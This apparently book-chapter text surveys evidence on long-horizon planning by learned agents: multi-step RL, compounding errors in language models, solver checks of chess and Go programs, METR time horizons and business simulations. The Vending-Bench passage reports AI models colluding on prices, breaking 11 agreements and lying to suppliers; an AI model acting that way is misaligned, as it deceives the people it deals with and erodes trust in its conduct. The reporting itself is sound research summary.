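Long tasks are also hard in the theory of learning, as the seventh-power growth in effort for low-rank problems showed. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data can overcome this in practice. Their agents learned to control simulated robots from a fixed record of behaviour, without acting themselves during training. In one task, a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes, and in two others it had to press buttons to solve a puzzle in which each press switches several lights. In the fourth, a humanoid robot had to find its way through a giant maze. The largest records had a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual number.

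The standard methods mostly learn values one step at a time. They adjust each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so an error in one estimate spreads to the estimate for the state before it. An alternative is to add up the actual rewards over n steps and use an estimate only after that, which shortens the chain of estimates. If each estimate in the chain adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error is about 41 for a chain of 4,096 estimates and 0.64 for a chain of 64.

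Park and colleagues tested this explanation on a simulated combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and any mistake sends it back to the start. As the lock grew longer, performance declined less with learning over 64 steps at a time than with one-step learning. One-step learning had much larger value errors, even though the two methods satisfied their own learning equations about equally well. Larger networks and different settings helped little.

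The table shows average success rates, in per cent, for some of the methods on the robot tasks. The last column is for double SHARSA, a method that learns values over several steps and also uses them to choose subgoals.

| Task | Recorded steps | One-step values | Multi-step values | Imitation | Imitation with subgoals | Multi-step values and subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 16 |
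| 4 × 5 light puzzle | 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 0 | 5 | 98 |
| 4 × 6 light puzzle | 1 billion | 16 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 10 million | 25 | 82 | 5 | 22 | 85 |

Multi-step values accounted for most of the improvement in the puzzles and the maze, while the cubes required subgoals. The networks and most of the training were the same with one-step and multi-step values, so the comparison is strong evidence that the long horizon limited the agents. But shortening it did not solve every task. On the cubes, the simpler version of SHARSA fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion. These methods also use only two levels of planning, and they assume that short stretches of the recorded behaviour are close to optimal.

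Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, let the agent choose how many steps to combine instead of fixing the number, and report better results than fixed-step methods across 50 tasks from the same collection. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that the policy itself also responds less to information about the goal as the goal gets further away. In that paper's tests, SHARSA did poorly on datasets of the usual size, so the gains in the table may depend on very large ones.

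### Errors in long chains of steps

Even an agent that has a perfect plan can fail to carry it out. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of finishing a plan of 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, 6,931 steps. For a 90% chance of finishing, the plan can have only about 10 steps at 99% reliability and about 105 at 99.9%.

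Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) emphasises instead that no constant error rate allows tasks of unlimited length if mistakes are permanent. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, an agent has to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

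Sinha and colleagues measured how well language models carry out a plan they are given. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best one tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free after 15 turns.

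The models' error rates also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models performed better than smaller ones after a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Earlier errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

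Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. The comparison is rough, because a model can add numbers in any order and doesn't have to add them one step at a time.

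*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) avoids that weakness by having a language model carry out MD5, a procedure that scrambles data through a long series of operations, each of which needs the exact result of earlier ones. The model worked through a chain of 196 tool calls, which an agent with 99% reliability on each call would complete only 14% of the time. To reduce errors, it repeated elementary operations and compared the answers. *LEAD* (2026) finds that isolating each step from the rest of the work improves reliability more than shortening the history given to the model. Models seem particularly weak at keeping track of progress. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserting extra blocks of text harmed a model's running count far more than its work on the individual steps. These tests measure task length in steps, whereas METR's time horizons measure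 it by how long tasks take people.

The formula changes if the agent can repair its mistakes. If an agent with 99% reliability notices and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps instead of 69. If it fixes only one in six, it has an even chance of finishing 83. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of three older language models that had to correct themselves without outside help. GPT-3.5 got 66% of answers right at first and fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model got 94% right at first but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because they were harder to spot. After correction, about 5% of its answers remained wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5.

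An agent that can test its work has better evidence of its mistakes than one that only rereads it. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested current models on writing programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes in which each stage has to set off the next. In one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell sharply at around five stages. Both models' scores declined more slowly when they worked inside a coding tool, possibly because such a tool lets a model run its program and fix what fails.

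## How close learned agents come to optimal play and control

For most tasks, nobody can measure how far a learned agent falls short of optimal. In some problems, though, exact methods have produced the true values or the best actions, so researchers can check an agent's decisions against them. The results often differ from those of matches against people, because a program can beat every human and still play far from optimally.

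### Chess endings

Nobody has solved chess from its starting position, but programs have solved every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. An endgame tablebase lists the result of each such position under perfect play. A program computes the tablebase by working backwards from every checkmate, which it marks as a loss for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. This solves the Bellman equation for every position, with no discounting and with an opponent instead of chance choosing the reply. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Bellman was among the first to propose work on such databases.

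Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates values, and Monte Carlo tree search normally refines both. The test used endings with three or four pieces and covered every won or drawn position where a mistake was possible. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The table shows the total mistakes across six kinds of four-piece ending, which together contain 20.6 million of these positions.

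| Version of Leela | Mistakes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early network, no search | 2,061,880 | 1 in 10 |
| Early network, 400 passes of search | 171,936 | 1 in 120 |
| Strong network, no search | 47,581 | 1 in 430 |
| Strong network, 400 passes of search | 714 | 1 in 29,000 |

With three pieces on the board, the strong network with search made no mistakes. Leela is therefore very close to optimal in these endings, and it needs both training and search to play this well.

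The remaining mistakes are more common in rare kinds of position. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws. The strong network on its own made mistakes in 2% of these draws, compared with 0.15% of the winning positions. Mistakes were also more common in positions at an unusual distance from the end of the game, perhaps because few such positions appeared in its training.

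More search usually helped, but not always. In one position, Leela's network alone ranked a winning pawn move first. With searches of up to 1,600 passes, Leela switched to a king move that only draws, because the network overrated the positions after it. From 2,700 passes on, the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela played the pawn move.

This measure is lenient, since any move that keeps the win counts as correct even if it makes no progress. A program could play only correct moves and never deliver checkmate. Haque and colleagues did not determine how often Leela would run into the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

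*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added a sample of five-piece endings. Without search, Leela's network spoiled about 0.5% of the wins with three pieces, 0.9% with four and 1.7% with five, although the kinds of ending also differed. Stockfish, Leela's main rival, has a smaller network built for speed. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, 87% of that network's mistakes came in positions where White could have captured the pawn, which few human players would miss. In the four endings tested with search, searching as few as 400 positions per move removed most of both programs' mistakes.

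Search does not correct all of a network's errors. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that some five-piece endings are far too hard for even the strongest Leela network with deep search. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. It devoted 92.5% of that search to a different move, which its network had rated twice as likely to be best. The winning line also gives up so much material that it looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

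Designers can prevent a program's mistakes in solved positions by giving it the exact solutions. *Learning to Play* attributes much of the strength of Chinook, the world champion checkers program, to its database of eight-piece endings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used a database of all five-piece endings and some with six.

### Games with complete solutions

Researchers can check play from the first move to the last in a few games, including awari, a seed-capturing board game that John Romein and Henri Bal solved in 2002. According to Husna and Müller, the top programs, Marvin and Softwari, turned out to play a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, respectively. Before the game was solved, people had assumed that both programs were almost perfect.

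AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go to a superhuman level in 2018 by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its successor MuZero also learned its own model of each game. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) notes that neither method guarantees that a move is correct. Such networks can still help find exact solutions by guiding a solver towards the moves most likely to settle a position. In that paper's tests, a solver that kept training its network while it worked needed to search 22% as many positions as one with a fixed network.

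A computer can solve tic-tac-toe exactly in a moment, so learning gains nothing there, but the game is small enough to check a learned agent in every position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) found that AlphaZero's method played optimally against a perfect opponent, yet its value estimates were wrong in many positions, including some where the network confidently predicted a loss for a player with a certain win. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that play became considerably worse without search, so the search had been making up for a poor network.

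Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero's method on two harder games with exact solvers, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square of a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In sample games on square boards, the program matched the solver on every winning turn. It did much worse on boards that were not quite square, where no such simple rule exists.

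The researchers also trained a second version with an extra term that rewarded the network for choosing the solver's moves.

| Game | Training | Full games without a mistake | Agreement with solver in full games | Agreement in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 79% | 59% |
| Connect Four | Self-play and solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 61% | 50% |
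| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play and solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 47% | 40% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play and solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |

The same network played much better when trained on the solver's moves, so it was large enough to play better than it did. Self-play can teach a network wrong values, because a player in a lost position may still win if the opponent fails to exploit the earlier mistake. In Connect Four, players won from 14% of the positions that the solver scored as lost, and the network learned from those games that such positions were good.

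These were small university runs, so they do not show how well a larger program would do. The Connect Four solver gives higher scores to quicker wins, so some of the disagreements may only have delayed a win. The last column is based on only 34 to 56 positions per game.

Go has not been completely solved, but Husna and Müller found a part of it that can be. In their endgame puzzles, settled stones divide the unfinished fights into separate areas, so an exact solver can analyse each area and combine the results, much as the car rental firm can plan for each vehicle separately. White wins each puzzle by half a point with perfect play.

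KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. On the 22 original puzzles, its best network chose a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with a search of 100 visits. As the search grew further, up to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle KataGo never found the only winning move, and it estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% whatever White played. In matches against the solver, which started from mostly easier positions, KataGo kept 90.8% of its wins in the main set.

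These puzzles are unusual, and half a point is the smallest possible margin. But they show that a program stronger than any human can fail to tell a won position from a lost one, and that searching a thousand times as much may not help.

### Inventory and other business decisions

Stock control allows the same kind of comparison, with chance in place of an opponent. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, a paper from Amazon, began with a case that has a known solution. A shop orders stock at the start of each period, receives it at once and loses any sale it cannot fill. The best policy is to order up to a fixed level y*, where

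$$\Pr(\text{demand} \le y^*) = \frac{p - c + b}{p - c + b + h}$$

Here p is the selling price, c the purchase cost, b the penalty for a lost sale and h the cost of holding a unit until the next period. If an item sells for 10, costs 6 to buy and 1 to hold, and a lost sale carries no penalty, the ratio is 4/5. The shop should then stock enough to meet all demand in 80% of periods.

The learned policy was given each product's prices and costs and its demand in the last 32 periods, but not this formula or the true distribution of demand. After training on 40,000 simulated products, it earned an average of 4,549 per period on new ones, 0.41% less than the optimal policy's 4,568. A planner that was given the formula and the type of distribution, but had to estimate demand from the same 32 periods, earned exactly as much as the learned policy. Missing information about demand can therefore explain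 the whole gap, which supports the view that prediction is the limit, at least for a problem this easy to compute.

Inventory management suits learning because a shop's orders usually don't affect what customers want, so one record of demand is enough to calculate what any ordering policy would have earned. The training program runs its current policy on the record, calculates how profit would change with each of the network's parameters, and adjusts them to increase profit. But the record has to include customers who found the shelf empty, and real shops often don't know how many there were.

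Delivery delays make the problem much harder, because the state then includes every order on its way. Eight such orders with 20 possible sizes each have about 26 billion combinations, so researchers usually have to compare learned policies with good rules of thumb instead of the optimum.

In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (2018, published in a journal in 2022), Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning to three classic problems: one with lost sales and delayed delivery, one with two suppliers, and one with several connected stages of storage. Maggiar and colleagues summarise the result as matching common heuristics, and criticise most such studies for needing careful tuning. They report that their own method matched or beat established benchmarks on a range of problems with almost no tuning. An earlier version also beat standard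 ordering rules in live use at Amazon. Even so, in *AI in Inventory Management* (2025), Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues describe the practical results of deep reinforcement learning as mixed. Even when an agent matches a heuristic, we learn little about its optimality gap unless we know the heuristic's own gap.

In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matches or beats reinforcement learning on problems small enough for it to solve. One reason is that it converges faster. For each extra decimal digit of accuracy, value iteration needs a fixed number of additional sweeps, while an estimate that averages random samples needs about 100 times as many samples.

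Rawat also collects several cases in which companies measured learned policies in live use. The ride-hailing company DiDi pairs waiting passengers with idle drivers every two seconds, using an exact method to find the pairing with the highest total score. One part of each score, calculated with a learned value function, is how much more the driver can expect to earn later from the trip's destination than from the current location. In a two-week test across five cities, driver income rose by 1.3% on average, with results ranging from a gain of 2.0% to a loss of 0.7%.

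A Chinese hotel chain used a learned policy to set its average discount as bookings came in for each night. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% in five hotels, compared with a weighted combination of similar hotels. Before learning began, the firm had made the problem small enough that the policy needed a table of only 330 values, for 10 booking periods, 11 levels of revenue and 3 discounts. A conventional optimiser divided the rooms among types of customer.

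Both figures are gains over each company's previous method. The hotels' larger gain may only mean that their old method was worse. DiDi's earlier system was already strong, and its 1.3% gain could be most of the possible improvement or a small part of it.

### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Opponents in a game may study a strategy to exploit it, so an optimal strategy has to hold up against all of them. Researchers measure how far a strategy falls short by its exploitability, which is the average amount it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. Results against ordinary opponents may not reveal this weakness. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each will break even on average against someone who mixes all three equally, but will lose 40% of games and win only 30% against someone who always plays paper.

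Stratego is a game with hidden information in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players. One network learns to choose moves through self-play, and another learns to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples many plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces and simulates how the game would continue from them after each candidate move. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the main training run used about 1/500 as much computation as an earlier program that did not reach the top human level.

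Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that did not adapt to him, so the result is also some evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit. In the real-time strategy game Generals.io, the program described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) beat the two strongest humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

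None of these scores measures the distance from optimal play. Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best reply to the program, which is itself an enormous partially observed planning problem. An approximate test is to train an opponent against the program and measure how much the opponent wins.

Wang and colleagues trained opponents to exploit specific weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. Husna and Müller report that these opponents won over 99% of games when KataGo played without search and more than 97% when it used some search. An optimal player that played each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo is therefore nearly as far from optimal as a player can be in the worst case, although it beats every human in ordinary play.

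The two results are compatible because they weight positions differently. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. Its average results hardly suffer, but an opponent who can steer every game into such a position may win them all. A bound on average error, such as the one for Jentzen and colleagues' networks, does not rule out these losses. The 10 × 11 Chomp network has the same weakness on a small scale. It made no mistakes in full games against itself but disagreed with the solver in 17% of random positions.

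The figures for KataGo suggest that a modest amount of search does not fix its weaknesses. Training on positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches may help. One such method, Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit (2023), gives the network more training on positions deep in the game. Kong and colleagues describe it but did not test it. Adding a solver's moves to the training data helped in Connect Four and Chomp, but full-board Go has no solver. Developers can also train a program on the games it lost to an attacker. They then have to train a new attacker against the retrained program to check for other weaknesses, and even if that attacker finds none, a better one might.

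### Whether networks look ahead internally

Leela's network plays well even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that a program using only the network's suggested moves reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess. That is below the best humans but far above most amateurs. The network might play this well by recognising familiar patterns or by working out some of a move's consequences internally. A network that works out consequences should cope better with unfamiliar positions.

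Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for such calculations inside the network. They trained simpler components to imitate each layer, using many features of which only a few are active at a time. Many features had a recognisable meaning, such as a square that a bishop can reach. The researchers then removed one feature at a time and measured how much this changed later features and the probability of a particular move. From these measurements, they mapped the calculations behind each candidate move.

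In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 guards that square. The map showed the network passing information about the bishop's control to later layers and accounting for a black rook that defends along the same row. However, the network gave too much weight to defensive considerations around White's pawn on g2, so it gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Across positions, the calculations for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel.

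The experiment is good evidence that the network computes some consequences of a move, such as which pieces guard the destination square. It is much weaker evidence of planning, because this example involves a single move with no reply. A program that tried every legal move and checked the rules would have found the checkmate immediately.

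## What AI agents achieve over long horizons in open environments

Researchers can check a chess endgame move against a tablebase, but they have no exact solution for writing software or running a shop. In such open environments, they instead compare agents with people and track trends over time. This evidence shows how useful agents are and how fast they improve, but not how far they fall short of optimal performance.

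### Software tasks that take people days

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve of the form

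$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person just under seven hours, and a 99% chance of completing one that takes a person about 16 minutes.

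The curve averages very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was first estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The table compares this rate with earlier estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

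| Models released | Tasks used | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original 170 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original 170 | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Revised 228 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | Original 170 | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | Revised 228 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | New, harder tasks added | About 110 days |

The choice of tasks changes the estimates, so the last row does not show that progress has slowed. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. In the January 2026 revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

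*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same holds for the new tasks, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

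The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

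Despite these uncertainties, the trend is strong evidence that approximate planning is enough for this kind of work. There are nearly 10¹⁹⁸ possible texts of 100 characters, more than there are legal positions in Go, and the agents write programs far longer than that. If exponential growth in the number of possibilities were the limiting factor, the agents would have failed at much shorter tasks.

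### Why a long task is not a long-range plan

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, or how many steps the model can take. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share them out. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

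METR's time horizons show that agents can keep a long piece of work coherent, but they provide almost no evidence on Barak and Edelman's claim that unpredictability limits long-range strategy. Someone who debugs a program for 27 hours can run it after every change and see immediately whether the change worked. Most of the uncertainty is about the program as it is now, and tests can reduce it. A city council might choose the site of an airport in one afternoon, which makes the decision a short task on METR's scale, but not learn for 20 years whether it chose well.

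METR's recent tests include a few tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because answers cannot be checked automatically and results may take a long time to arrive.

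These weaknesses fit the view that agents lack knowledge and feedback more than they lack computing power, but they may not last. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated every model clearly below the bar.

### Work for real employers and clients

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use by their own staff. It looks at the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability. According to Faisal, Naam's figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long for OpenAI, or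 roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours.

The comparison is rough, because Naam took the longer figures from a reconstruction that converts other benchmark scores into METR's units. Employees may also keep easy tasks for themselves or hand over unusually difficult ones. But OpenAI's own results point the same way. Its November 2026 post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks are far shorter than the 27 hours METR reports for a similar success rate, though the 46% is twice the 23% that OpenAI measured in March.

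Missing knowledge probably explains part of the difference. METR compares its agents to a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project, whereas a company's existing staff know why someone wrote a piece of code and which experiments failed. An agent may be able to get much of this knowledge from records and colleagues. If so, better access to information would help it more than a longer search.

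The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

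This gives broader support than METR's software tasks do to the view that approximation is enough, because clients' requests can be vague and judges assess the whole result. It also shows that a limit that looks fundamental can move quickly. But an agent can match a professional without finding the best possible design, and the test ends when the agent delivers the work. Judges can see whether a shop's packaging looks professional, for example, but not whether it increases sales over the next two years.

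### Running a shop for a simulated year

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, comes closer to long-term management. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes the rules. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It finds suppliers through internet searches, negotiates with them by email, and decides what to stock and what to charge. Sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week.

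A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than fit in the model's context window, so the model has to keep notes. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also reports that some suppliers try to exploit the agent and some deliveries come late or not at all. Because luck affects the result, the score is the average of five runs.

In a competitive version of the test in mid-2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same busy street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

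Exact planning would be infeasible here. Ten products with 20 possible stock levels each have about 10¹³ combinations, before counting prices, late deliveries and the other agents' plans. The agent still multiplied its starting money by 22, though this was probably well short of what is possible. When Andon Labs launched the test in 2025, it estimated that a good player with no competitors could make about $63,000 in the year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because rival machines reduce what anyone can earn.

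Most failures in these tests did not come from too little search. In the first version of Vending-Bench, in 2025, models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops of messages. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a model run a real shop. It could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but it lost money in the first phase because its mistakes accumulated and customers talked it into discounts. The second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that it introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped.

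A simulated year also contains fewer long-range decisions than its length suggests. If a price is too high, sales fall within days and the agent can lower it. Setting prices this way takes less foresight than choosing where to build a factory. Since the simulation stops after a year, an agent also loses little by ruining its reputation near the end, whereas a real owner who broke 11 agreements might face the consequences over the next decade. High scores therefore show that agents can manage a business through frequent corrections, but are weak evidence that they can plan for distant rewards.

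### Forecasting events months ahead

The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems, which it calls bots, with professional human forecasters on questions about future events. The table shows the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
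|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while −0.26 means about 0.3% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

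In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and bots. No AI had won it before. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot run by Metaculus finished 37th in the summer of 2025 and another finished 33rd in the spring of 2026. Specialised systems were already doing better by then. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that one from Preseen, a company he works with, came third that spring.

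Another comparison, ForecastBench, gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems in July 2026 with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier contests. But some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is itself a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it after correction for the number of tests. A system could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions by doing little more than copying the market price.

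This gives some support to the view that prediction is what limits agents. If the market already reflects nearly all the available information, further reasoning cannot add much. The Metaculus results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the bots were worse than the professionals and have just caught up. If the bots move well ahead over the next few seasons, the professionals were not close to the limit, but if the bots stay level while AI improves quickly at other tasks, a limit near the professionals' level becomes more likely.

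Barak and Edelman's argument also implies that any advantage AI has over people should shrink as they forecast further ahead. The seasonal contests can't test this because their questions resolve within a few months and the bots don't yet have a clear lead over professionals. Most evidence on long-range forecasting comes from human forecasters. In his early studies, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance about five years out. The cause might be a limit on how predictable the world is or a limit on the experts' ability, and we could find out which only by testing better forecasters.

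### Hurricanes and the limits of weather forecasting

Weather forecasting provides data on how an AI system's advantage changes with the length of the forecast. The French news agency AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In September, the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts for the 2026 season so far with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The model had predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about equally well.

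The two results are about the same size. If the typical error grows by 40% with each extra day, a model that gains a day has a 29% smaller error. Neither result shows any sign that AI's advantage disappears within five days.

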